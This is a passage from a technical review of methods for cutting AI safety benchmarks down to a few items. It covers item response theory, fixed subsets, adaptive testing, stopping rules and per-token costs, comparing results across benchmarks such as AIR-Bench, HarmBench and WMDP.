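When two models fail the same number of items but not the same ones, IRT assigns higher ability to the model that failed the items with lower discrimination. This changed the rankings little on the six safety benchmarks, where rank correlations between ability and safety score ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Li, Tang and colleagues found larger changes on some general benchmarks with a three-parameter IRT model. On the science test ARC, two models that answered 71.3% and 71.4% of the questions correctly ranked 270th and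 2,612th by ability among about 4,000 models.

To check whether ranking models by estimated ability is better than ranking them by raw score, an evaluator could estimate ability from half the items and test whether it predicts failures on the other half better than the raw score does. The wide range of abilities on Anthropic Red Team doesn't show which ranking is better. To separate models near the maximum, an evaluator needs items that they fail more often. Without such items, the number of failures and its margin of error are easier to interpret than an ability of 6.06.

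### Predicting difficulty from the prompt

All these methods need results from many models to estimate an item's properties. This is expensive for a benchmark that regularly adds prompts, as AIR-Bench Live does. Truong and colleagues tried to predict an item's difficulty from its text alone.

They used Llama 3 8B to turn each question into 4,096 numbers that represent its content, and a linear formula to convert those numbers into a predicted difficulty. They fitted one formula for each dataset and one for all 22 together, with a short description of the dataset added to every question. IRT models with predicted difficulties reproduced the responses about as well as IRT models with difficulties estimated in the usual way. The result held when they replaced Llama with a Mistral model.

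Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. It produced 64 candidates at a time, and the researchers kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. The predicted difficulty differed from the target by an average of 0.12 to 0.15 units, but the actual difficulty could be further off.

The researchers generated two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and tested 35 real models on the original and generated questions. For the eight models left out of the fitting, abilities on the two kinds of questions had a correlation of 0.81. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. This result is encouraging but too imprecise to justify replacing a benchmark with generated questions.

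Truong and colleagues used the one-parameter model, so their method predicts only difficulty. It can't identify items with high discrimination, which are the most valuable for a short test. A confusing prompt and a well-designed one may be equally difficult, and an evaluator needs responses from real models to tell which one separates safe models from unsafe ones. The evaluator can still use the predicted difficulty as a starting point for a new item and correct it as results come in.

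## Cutting a benchmark to a fixed subset

An evaluator who knows what each item contributes can choose a short list of items once and give it to every model. All models then answer the same questions, so their results are easy to compare, and the items can run in parallel. But some items will be too easy or too hard for any particular model.

### The procedure

Both safety studies, and much of the work on capability tests, follow roughly these steps:

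1. Remove the items on which every model got the same result, and record that result.
2. Divide the models into calibration models and held-out models.
3. Choose k items using only the calibration models' responses.
4. Estimate each held-out model's full score, or its place in the ranking, from its responses to those k items.
5. Do the same with random subsets of k items, compare the errors, and repeat everything with new splits.

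A subset must be tested on held-out models, ones not used to choose its items, because an item can separate the calibration models well by luck. In the Stanford student project *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath kept the 5% of items with the most information from a 565-item version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Rank agreement was 0.96, compared with 0.78 for random subsets. But the project describes no held-out models, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

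The calibration models should also cover the whole range of scores, because results from strong models alone show little about which items separate weak ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) therefore sorted models into ten bands by score on the full benchmark and drew calibration models from every band in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*.

The random subsets need the same treatment as the selected one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew 100 random sets at each length, with the same number of items from each benchmark as the selected test, and estimated full scores with the same formula. Any difference in error then comes from the choice of items. Without this comparison, readers could credit a selection rule with savings that any small sample would have achieved.

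### Stratified random sampling

The simplest improvement on a random sample is to divide the items into groups, called strata, and draw from each group separately. The groups can be risk categories, which require no earlier results, or levels of difficulty, which do. The estimate weights each group by its share of the full benchmark:

estimated score = sum over groups of (share of the benchmark × pass rate on the sampled items)

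The weights let an evaluator sample extra items from a small but important category without distorting the total score. If a benchmark contains several wordings of the same request, the sample should include only one of them.

Stratifying usually saves a modest number of items. Suppose a model passes 90% of one half of a benchmark and 50% of the other. A response drawn at random from the whole benchmark has a variance of 0.21, while the variance within the two halves averages 0.17. A stratified sample therefore needs about a fifth fewer items for the same precision. In Ramprasath's test on MMLU, stratifying by difficulty raised rank agreement from 0.78 to 0.82.

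Other methods also choose items by their content. *Scales++* (2025) selects them by the cognitive demands of each task. It estimated full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of capability tests, from 0.5% of the items, with an average error of 2.9%. This kind of method suits a new benchmark that few models have been tested on. But Ling and colleagues caution that items with very different wording may test the same ability.

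### Total and marginal Fisher information

The remaining rules use earlier models' responses. Total Fisher information is the simplest rule that uses IRT. It adds up the information an item gives about each calibration model and keeps the k items with the highest totals.

This rule tends to choose items that repeat one another. Suppose there are four calibration models, three with ability 0 and one with ability 3, and three items with discrimination 2. Items A and B have difficulty 0, and item C has difficulty 3. A and B each give 1.0 unit of information about each of the three weaker models and 0.01 about the strongest, for a total of 3.01. Item C gives 0.01 about each of the weaker models and 1.0 about the strongest, for a total of 1.03. A two-item test would therefore consist of A and B:

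| Items | Standard error at ability 0 | Standard error at ability 3 | Sum over the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A subset made up of items A and B provides almost no information about the strongest model. Item B has high total informativeness, but item A already covers the same three models.

Marginal Fisher information avoids this by adding one item at a time, each time choosing the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors given the items already chosen. In the example, it starts with A and then adds C. A variant with quotas sorts the items into four groups by difficulty and picks from each group in turn, so the test covers the whole range of difficulty even if the information estimates are poor.

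Neither version accounts for the overlap between two wordings of the same request, because the information formula counts both in full. An evaluator who uses these rules on AIR-Bench 2024 should therefore select at most one wording of each base prompt.

### Anchor Points and DISCO

Anchor Points, from 2024, groups items that the same models pass and fail, then keeps one representative of each group. The original method uses the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, which developers of closed models often don't reveal. Spagliardi and colleagues adapted it to use only passes and failures. In their version, the distance between two items is 1 minus the correlation between the items' results. A clustering program then looks for the k representatives that minimize the total distance from every item to its nearest representative. The final score weights each representative by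 the number of items in its group.

In the invented response matrix from the first section, four items vary between models. Items 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.61 and form one group, while items 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.67 and form another. With items 2 and 4 as representatives, each counts twice:

| Model | Item 2 | Item 4 | Estimated share of the four items passed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
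| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The two items preserve the order except for a tie between A and B. If items 2 and 3 concern fraud and items 4 and 5 concern medical advice, the short test also includes one item on each topic, although the method did not use the topics to choose them. A 20-item test chosen this way may not contain the items of the 10-item test, so lengthening a test can mean starting again.

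DISCO, from 2026, chooses the items on which models disagree most. Spagliardi and colleagues' version ranks items by entropy, calculated from the share p of calibration models that pass:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when half the models pass an item and falls steadily toward zero as the pass rate p approaches 0 or 1. It therefore ranks items in the same order as the variance p(1 − p), so an evaluator can apply this version of DISCO in a spreadsheet without fitting an IRT model.

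Like total Fisher information, DISCO doesn't account for repetition between items. Items 2, 4 and 5 of the invented matrix have the same entropy, so DISCO could choose 4 and 5. Model D would then tie with A for first place, although D passed only half of the four items. DISCO also doesn't separate useful disagreement from noise. If a judge scored an item by tossing a coin, about half the models would pass, and DISCO would rank the item at the top.

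### Estimating the full score

A subset of informative items usually has a different average score from the full benchmark. If DISCO can fill the subset with items that half the models pass, the models' average score on it is about 50%, even if their average on the full benchmark is 95%. The subset score can still rank models, but it must be converted before it is reported as a full-benchmark score.

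Two methods from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, introduced such conversions for capability tests and cut collections of benchmarks to 1–3% of their items. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the main version of tinyBenchmarks groups items with similar IRT parameters and keeps a representative of each group. It then estimates a new model's ability from its answers to those items and predicts its chance of passing every other item. The final estimate combines the average of these predictions with a weighted score like that of Anchor Points.

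metabench divides the range of abilities into as many bands as the short test has items, and selects the most informative item for each band. This avoids the repetition that results from selecting items by total Fisher information. A flexible curve fitted to the calibration models then converts the short test's results into a score for the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a similar curve, with both the short-test score and the estimated ability as inputs.

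Later work on capability tests reports even larger reductions. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, cut HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 10,000 items to 50, and 95% of the models stayed within 5% of their original position in the ranking. That standard is loose for a long leaderboard, since it allows a shift of 50 places among 1,000 models.

### Results on six safety benchmarks

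Spagliardi and colleagues tested these rules on ten held-out models at a time. The table shows average rank agreement at one test length per benchmark. "Random with IRT" means they chose items at random but ranked models by estimated ability instead of raw score. For most benchmarks, they used the length at which adaptive testing first reached an agreement of 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where they stopped at just over 3,000 items.

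| Rule | AIR-Bench 2024 (6 of 5,694) | Anthropic Red Team (51 of 1,000) | HarmBench (17 of 400) | SafetyBench (over 3,000 of 11,435) | SimpleSafetyTests (20 of 100) | WMDP biology (78 of 1,273) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Fisher | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Marginal Fisher with quotas | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Total Fisher | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
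| Anchor Points | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DISCO | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random with IRT | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A rank agreement of 0.90 among ten models still allows many ranking errors. If a short test swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list, rank agreement would still be 0.94. With only ten models per split, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between rules probably mean nothing.

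Total Fisher information is the weakest of the selection rules. On Anthropic Red Team, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.78 for random sampling, and it was still behind with 260 items (0.87 against 0.96). Marginal Fisher information uses the same item estimates but reached 0.87, and 0.97 with 260 items, so total Fisher information probably does worse because it selects items that repeat each other.

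Averaged over the six benchmarks, marginal Fisher information (with or without quotas), Anchor Points and DISCO all score about 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.84 for random sampling. These figures give little support to Spagliardi and colleagues' conclusion that marginal Fisher information is generally more reliable than Anchor Points and DISCO for very short tests. DISCO did best on the two benchmarks where most items are easy, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, perhaps because the items that models disagree on most there are the few that strong models sometimes fail.

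The most striking savings are on AIR-Bench 2024, where a fixed test of about 11 items, 99.8% fewer than the full benchmark, gave a rank agreement of 0.90. However, 38 random items, 99.3% fewer than the full benchmark, gave 0.93. With Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices given earlier, the 27 extra responses would cost at most 55 cents per model, which hardly justifies fitting an IRT model to avoid them. For agent tasks at $1.84 per attempt, 27 extra attempts would cost about $50 per model.

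An evaluator can predict how well random sampling will work before trying other ways of choosing items. If model scores are spread evenly from 15% to 89%, the formula for the correlation between measured and true scores gives 0.76 for 6 items and 0.95 for 38, close to the observed values of 0.73 and 0.93. When the predicted correlation is high enough for the purpose, choosing items more carefully adds little.

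### Where random sampling does as well or better

Random sampling matched the Fisher rules on HarmBench. The models differ a lot on this benchmark, so 17 random items are enough for a rank agreement of about 0.9. Of the 77 models here, 19 scored above 0.95, and if the mean pass rate of 0.67 that Stewart and colleagues found also holds for these models, the standard deviation of the scores must be at least 0.16. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmark is easy to shorten because the models differ little on it, but small differences would make a ranking harder to recover.

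IRT may also suit HarmBench poorly. Stewart and colleagues found that a single dimension doesn't adequately explain the responses, so a rule that assumes a single ability may leave out items that measure something else, such as the copyright requests. Anchor Points doesn't make that assumption, and it had slightly higher agreement than the other methods.

On SafetyBench, selection helped only in very short tests. With 19 items, rules that use IRT reached about 0.71 and random sampling about 0.46. With 68 items, marginal Fisher was slightly behind random sampling (0.68 against 0.70), although the version with quotas was still ahead at 0.84. Random sampling needed the fewest items to reach 0.90, about 556. With over 3,000 items, random sampling was at 0.97 and marginal Fisher at 0.82.

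The problem on SafetyBench is probably the choice of items. Random items ranked models equally well whether Spagliardi and colleagues used raw scores or estimated abilities, so the ability estimates can't be the main cause. Holding out ten models left only 19 to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items. With so few models, many of the highest discrimination estimates are high by chance, and a rule that picks the items with the highest estimates will pick these too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed standard IRT methods.

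On WMDP, with the same 19 calibration models, the fixed rules scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and random sampling scored 0.86. With so few calibration models, a stratified random sample is safer unless the test has to be extremely short.

### Short tests for a suite of benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had many more calibration models and tried to shorten a whole suite. They built a separate 25-item test for each of three abilities that they identified across eight benchmarks. The three tests have 75 items in total, less than 2% of the suite. These are the results for held-out models:

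| Test | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank agreement, selected items | Rank agreement, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

If error falls with the square root of the number of items, a test of randomly chosen items would need about 43 items to match the selected test of refusal strictness, 34 for truthfulness and 27 for contextual harm. Selection therefore saves about 18, 9 and 2 items, respectively. The comparison is fair and the gains are real, but most of the reduction from 5,067 items comes from using fewer items, regardless of how they are chosen.

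Separate tests worked better than a single test covering all eight benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over all eight, rank agreement on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell from 0.73 to 0.60. The separate truthfulness test also estimated TruthfulQA scores with an error of 0.052, compared with 0.065 for randomly chosen items.

They also tested a single fixed subset against the combined score on all eight benchmarks. It was more accurate than random items at lengths from 10 to 50 items, but less accurate at longer lengths. One reason may be that the most informative items run out, which is how Spagliardi and colleagues explain a similar pattern on AIR-Bench. Another may be that the full score also depends on items that have little to do with the main abilities. A random sample includes more of these as it grows, while a subset chosen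 for informativeness keeps leaving them out.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies a version of IRT with several abilities to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them safety benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in all. It ranks the questions by how well they separate models, while keeping a mix of easy and hard ones. The top-ranked 10% generally gave nearly the same estimates of the models' safety and reasoning abilities as the full set, and the top 50% often came even closer.

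The announcement gives no figures for this result and no comparison with random subsets. Ten percent is still about 3,400 questions, around 200 per benchmark, and a random sample of that size would probably preserve the overall results fairly well too. Ai2 also chose and tested the questions on the same benchmarks it had used to fit the method, so its result is weaker evidence than the three 25-item tests.

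Ai2 notes that the estimates used to identify the most informative safety questions also make it easy to remove them, and an unsafe model could then pass the weakened test. This risk applies to every selection rule. Anyone who publishes a shortened test should therefore say which rule they used, so that others can repeat the selection.

### Item selection as a regression problem

Bowyer and colleagues argue that shortening a benchmark is a familiar statistical problem that doesn't need IRT. An evaluator has to choose a few items that predict the full score well (feature selection) and then find the best formula for combining them into a prediction (regression).

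The invented matrix shows what the second step can contribute. With items 2 and 4, fitting a simple regression to the five models gives:

predicted full score = 0.31 + 0.21 × (result on item 2) + 0.21 × (result on item 4)

The regression formula has a root mean squared error of 0.056. The Anchor Points weights, with the known results on items 1 and 6 added back, give an error of 0.105 from the same two responses. The comparison overstates regression's advantage because the formula was fitted to the models it predicts, but it shows that a better formula can reduce the error without changing the items.

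For real benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The penalty is useful because a few dozen models are too few to estimate hundreds of weights reliably. Kernel ridge regression, a more flexible version, also accounts for pairs of items, since passing both may be more informative than the two passes considered separately.

The minimum redundancy maximum relevance method starts with the item whose results are most closely related to the full score. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance (its relation to the full score) to redundancy (its average relation to the items already chosen). Unlike marginal Fisher information, this method directly penalizes a reworded prompt that gets the same results as the original.

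Bowyer and colleagues tested the combination on 13 sets of results from capability benchmarks, using 15, 30 or 50 calibration models. With 30 or 50 models, it had smaller errors and better rank agreement than the other methods, including Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and metabench. With 15 models, tinyBenchmarks' broader selection gave smaller errors, though not better rankings. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks also improved when kernel ridge regression replaced their formulas and their items stayed the same.

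This is a strong argument against fitting an IRT model only to predict full scores from a fixed subset. Regression is simpler and faster, and it works with graded scores such as HELM Safety's five-point scale. But for graded scores, the new selection method was not consistently better than trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that predicted best, so an evaluator with graded safety results could start with the random search.

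The case against IRT is limited because none of the 13 sets comes from a safety benchmark, and the small calibration groups put metabench at a disadvantage, since it needs many models for a good fit. The regression also overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest. This would be a serious fault on a saturated safety benchmark, where most models score near the top. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the calibration models.

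Unlike this regression, IRT puts models on a common scale when they have answered different items, which adaptive testing requires, and gives a standard error for each ability estimate. For a fixed subset, it is sensible to try regression on a stratified random sample first and adopt a more elaborate method only if it does clearly better on held-out models.

### Shortening a benchmark and repairing it

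Removing an item because it adds little information is different from removing it because it is faulty. A clear request for help with a bombing that every model refuses is a good item, although it doesn't help rank the models. Models' scores may vary a lot on an item with a wrong answer key, and a rule such as DISCO may even select it.

The statistics used to choose a subset can also help find wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses responses from 114 models to search 20,986 multiple-choice items for wrong labels. To check the method, the researchers sorted items into correctly labelled, mislabelled and subjective. The subjective group matters for safety benchmarks because people may reasonably disagree about whether a response is harmful. The statistics can flag such items, but a reviewer still has to read each one and decide whether to correct, keep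 or remove it.

Repair and shortening also need different tests of success. A shortened benchmark should reproduce the full benchmark's results, but a repaired one should change them wherever the old scores were wrong, so close agreement with the old ranking doesn't show that a repair worked. Ling and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that estimate the original full score and methods that keep only difficult or discriminating items and score models on those. The second kind produces a score on a new benchmark, which isn't comparable with published results from the old one.

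An evaluator who plans to both repair a benchmark and shorten it should repair the items first, rescore every calibration model, and then choose the subset. A subset chosen before the repairs would be designed to reproduce the errors in the full benchmark.

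## Choosing items one at a time for each model

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier responses, so it avoids most items that are too easy or too hard for that model. Educational testing has used this approach since at least the 1980s. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, and Spagliardi and colleagues applied the resulting procedure, Fluid Benchmarking, to safety benchmarks.

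### How an adaptive test works

The evaluator first fits a two-parameter model to the calibration models' results. The item parameters then stay fixed while a new model takes the test:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0, the average.
2. Calculate how much Fisher information each unused item would give at the current estimate, and send the model the item with the most.
3. Score the response as 1 or 0.
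4. Update the estimate, using all the responses so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the test reaches a set length or precision.

The update in step 4 uses a prior in which abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new estimate is the value of θ that satisfies this equation:

θ = sum over the items given of a × (x − P)

Here x is the result (1 or 0), a is the item's discrimination, and P is the chance of passing, as before. The less likely a result was under the current estimate, the more it changes the estimate. The prior adds 1 to the items' total information, so the standard error is 1 / √(1 + total information).

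Here are five invented items, with the information each would give at the three estimates that come up in the example:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at 0 | Information at 0.52 | Information at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | **1.00** | Used | Used |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.80** | Used |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.55** |
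| E | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

At ability 0, item A gives the most information, so the model gets it first and passes. Its ability estimate rises to 0.52. At that ability, the chance of passing A is 74%, and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52, so the estimate satisfies the equation.

Item B is now the most informative, and the model fails it. The estimate drops to 2 × (1 − 0.648) − 2 × 0.199 ≈ 0.31. The model then passes item D, which raises the estimate to 0.58.

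Over three items, the standard error has fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.57. The 95% range for the model's ability still runs from about −0.5 to 1.7, so three items are too few. The model did not get item C, which it would pass about 96% of the time. A model that failed item A would have an estimate of −0.52 and would get item C next, so the two models would share only the first item.

An adaptive test is designed to give each model items that it has about an even chance of passing. A very cautious model and a careless one may therefore both pass about half of their items. Because their pass rates can't be compared, the evaluator has to report each model's estimated ability or convert it into a score on the full benchmark.

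### Models in training

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models during training, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each. They estimated item parameters from the responses of 102 other models. All six benchmarks measured capability or truthfulness, not refusals.

The study compared three approaches: the raw score on random items, an estimated ability from random items, and the full adaptive procedure. One measure was the distance between a model's ranks on two benchmarks for the same skill. With ten items, the average distance was 20.0 places for raw scores, 14.1 for estimated abilities and 10.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 items, the averages were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, and the adaptive test kept little of its advantage.

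Adaptive selection did more to reduce fluctuations in the results between checkpoints. Even with 500 items, the adaptive test fluctuated about half as much as either kind of random test, which makes it easier for a developer to tell whether the latest round of training changed anything. The best items also changed during training, from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end, so a short fixed subset can't suit both stages.

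The adaptive test also included fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item test drawn at random from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test.

Estimating ability from random items helped in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, but it made little difference to the rankings that Spagliardi and colleagues obtained for most safety benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues tried to predict results on a different benchmark, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues compared each short test with raw scores on the same benchmark, which favours raw scores over ability estimates.

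### How few items a safety ranking needs

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test that gave a rank agreement of 0.90 among ten held-out models. The table also shows how long the advantage over random sampling lasted:

| Benchmark | Items for 0.90 agreement | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher, fixed | Random | Longest test before random sampling caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
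| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP biology | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 234 |

As noted in the previous section, adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench. On the other five, the adaptive test averages 0.91 and the fixed subset 0.88. The gap is small, and the comparison slightly favours the adaptive test because the researchers chose the test lengths at which it first passed 0.90.

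The figure of six items, a saving of 99.9%, is also uncertain. The abstract that Spagliardi and colleagues published for the machine-learning conference ICML gives 99.7%, or about 17 items. For a fixed subset, the saving is 99.8% in the preprint and 99.0% in the abstract.

Six items can still be enough for a rough ranking because the models on AIR-Bench differ so much. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.91 with the true values requires a standard error of about 0.46. That takes a total information of 4.8, or 0.8 per item, which an item with a discrimination of 1.8 provides when its difficulty matches the model's ability. By the same calculation, the six random items gave about 0.19 each, roughly a quarter as much.

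However, a standard error of 0.46 is too large to separate similar models. The difference between two models has a margin of error of about ±1.3 units, and if abilities follow a bell curve, about 63% of all pairs are closer together than that. The ranking is good overall because it puts models that are far apart in the right order.

Six items also provide almost no information about individual risks, because they can cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 categories, with one item in each. They cannot rule out rare failures either, because the procedure is designed to skip items that the model will almost certainly pass.

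### Estimating scores as well as ranks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined whether an adaptive test can recover the full score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% lower error than ten random items. Rank agreement was 0.92 to 0.94. Ten items are 1% to 3% of each benchmark, so the adaptive test cuts the cost of a full run by 97% to 99%.

As with fixed subsets, most of the saving comes from the test being short. By the same square-root rule, a random sample would need 15 to 23 items to match ten chosen adaptively. That is at most 13 extra responses, which for Claude Opus 5.5 cost at most 27 cents.

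The advantage also shrinks quickly as items are added. With 25 items, the adaptive test's error was only 4% to 21% lower than random sampling's. With 50, random sampling was as accurate or better on five of the eight benchmarks, although adaptive rankings still reached an agreement of 0.90 on seven. An evaluator who can collect 50 responses per benchmark therefore has little reason to use an adaptive test to estimate scores.

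Adaptive testing worked better on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than random sampling's, and random sampling needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items, the two methods' errors were too close to tell apart. The combined pool has more than 5,000 items, so an adaptive test takes longer to run out of informative ones.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to give every model the same number of items. It makes the cost predictable, but some models end up with much more precise estimates than others.

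A precision rule ends the test once the standard error falls below a threshold. With the prior described above, a threshold of 0.3 requires about ten items with a discrimination of 2, or 40 with a discrimination of 1, if every item's difficulty matches the model's ability. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold at the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The number of items needed for one model ranged from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway through.

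The test also needs a maximum length, because a benchmark may contain too few difficult items to measure a strong model precisely. Li, Tang and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, 41 items gave an average error in estimated ability of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. However, they calibrated the items on many more models than either safety study did, which made their item parameters more reliable.

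With fewer calibration models, a rule that stops the test at a target precision may stop it too soon. The procedure favours items with high estimated discrimination, and in the split-half test on AdvBench, such items kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination. If discrimination fell as much in an adaptive test, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the reported one, so a reported error of 0.3 would correspond to a true error of 0.44.

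A third rule stops when the ranking is clear. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, calculate the probability that model i is better than model j from their estimated abilities and standard errors:

P(i is better than j) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose two models have estimated abilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If both standard errors are 0.3, the probability that the first model is better is 92%, so the test continues. If both are 0.2, the probability is 98%, which exceeds the 97.5% needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The procedure stops when every pair of neighbours in the ranking meets this threshold. If the budget runs out first, it reports the remaining pairs as ties.

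Balkır and colleagues tried this on five general benchmarks with graded scores, such as the quality of a summary. They ranked four held-out models at a time. The stopping rule used 32% fewer items than giving every model as many as the most-tested one received, and it barely changed the quality of the ranking.

When the procedure ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. But it reported ties for 51% of pairs, while the full data left only 26% unresolved. The 99% accuracy therefore applies to about half of the pairs, probably the easier half. The procedure is still useful, because reporting a tie is better than ranking two models arbitrarily.

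The 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately. If five models were equally good, the chance of at least one false difference among the four pairs of neighbouring models would be about 18%, as Balkır and colleagues acknowledge. Checking after every item further increases the chance of error. In a standard significance test, checking ten times at the 5% level as the data grow produces a false difference about 19% of the time.

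Ling and colleagues describe a wider family of stopping rules, including the approach in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026). Some rules stop when a score, a rank or a difference is precise enough, and others remain valid no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. All save little testing when models score similarly, because telling them apart may require almost the full benchmark.

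### Counting tokens instead of items

The most informative item doesn't always give the most information per token. If one item gives 1.0 unit of information for 800 tokens and another gives 0.6 for 200, the second gives more than twice as much per token. Reaching 12 units would take 12 items like the first, using 9,600 tokens, or 20 items like the second, using 4,000. An evaluator can therefore divide each item's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use, and pick the item with the highest result.

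Refusals are short, so the expected cost of a safety item depends on how likely the model is to refuse. The estimate should also include the cost of reasoning tokens and the judge.

This rule also makes the test less likely to include requests that produce long responses, such as code or detailed instructions, and these requests may be the most dangerous. The token count doesn't show this effect, but an evaluator could prevent it by setting a minimum number of items for each kind of harm.

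Prices also differ between models. When two models are hard to separate, testing either one makes the comparison more precise. Balkır and colleagues choose the model with the highest value of

SE² / ((items already given + 1) × cost per item)

GPT-6 Astra's output costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna's. If responses have the same length and items are equally informative for both models, the formula gives Luna about ten times as many items as Astra, because the ratio of items settles near the square root of the price ratio. The comparison is then as precise as one with equal numbers of items, but costs about 40% less. In the experiments, this allocation and the stopping rule together cut costs by 39%. Balkır and colleagues leave varying the cost from item to item to later work.

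### Drawbacks of adaptive tests

An adaptive test is slow because it gives each model one item at a time, although the evaluator can test many models at once. The evaluator can shorten the wait by sending a model the items for every possible outcome of the next three steps together. With two outcomes per item, that is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 items, so a six-item test would take two rounds and 14 responses instead of six rounds and six responses.

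Different models also get different items, which makes comparisons depend on the item parameters. If two models respond to the same item and its estimated difficulty is wrong, the error affects both and largely cancels out. If they respond to different items, the error can put the wrong model ahead. A developer also can't look at the prompts that its model failed and a competitor's model passed, because the competitor's model may never have been given them.

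Repeating a test may not produce the same items, because a single changed result can alter the choice of every later item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same model services again. The typical service got a different result on 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge scores answers by their similarity to reference answers. At those rates, a ten-item test would have at least one changed result about a quarter of the time on Do-Not-Answer and 94% of the time on TruthfulQA. The evaluator should therefore keep a complete log of the items, responses, scores and estimates.

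Short adaptive tests are also easy to game. The first item is always the same, and a six-item test can draw on at most 63 items. A developer who knows the item parameters could find those items and train on them. Li, Tang and colleagues choose at random among the five most informative items. This makes the test harder to predict, but repeating it exactly requires the same random choices.

Adaptive tests may rank unfamiliar models better than fixed subsets do. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their items on OpenAI, Google and Meta models and then ranked a Mistral, a Qwen and an Amazon model. A fixed subset put these models in nearly the reverse order on the two TruthfulQA measures, while the adaptive test ranked them fairly well. But the fixed subset did as well or better on six of the nine measures, and with only three models, a single swap in the ranking changes the result a lot.

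Neither method works well for a model far better than all the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items that no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model is soon given these items, and the old parameters can't rank them by difficulty. The evaluator then has to run newer models on the full benchmark and fit the parameters again.

### When calibration pays for itself

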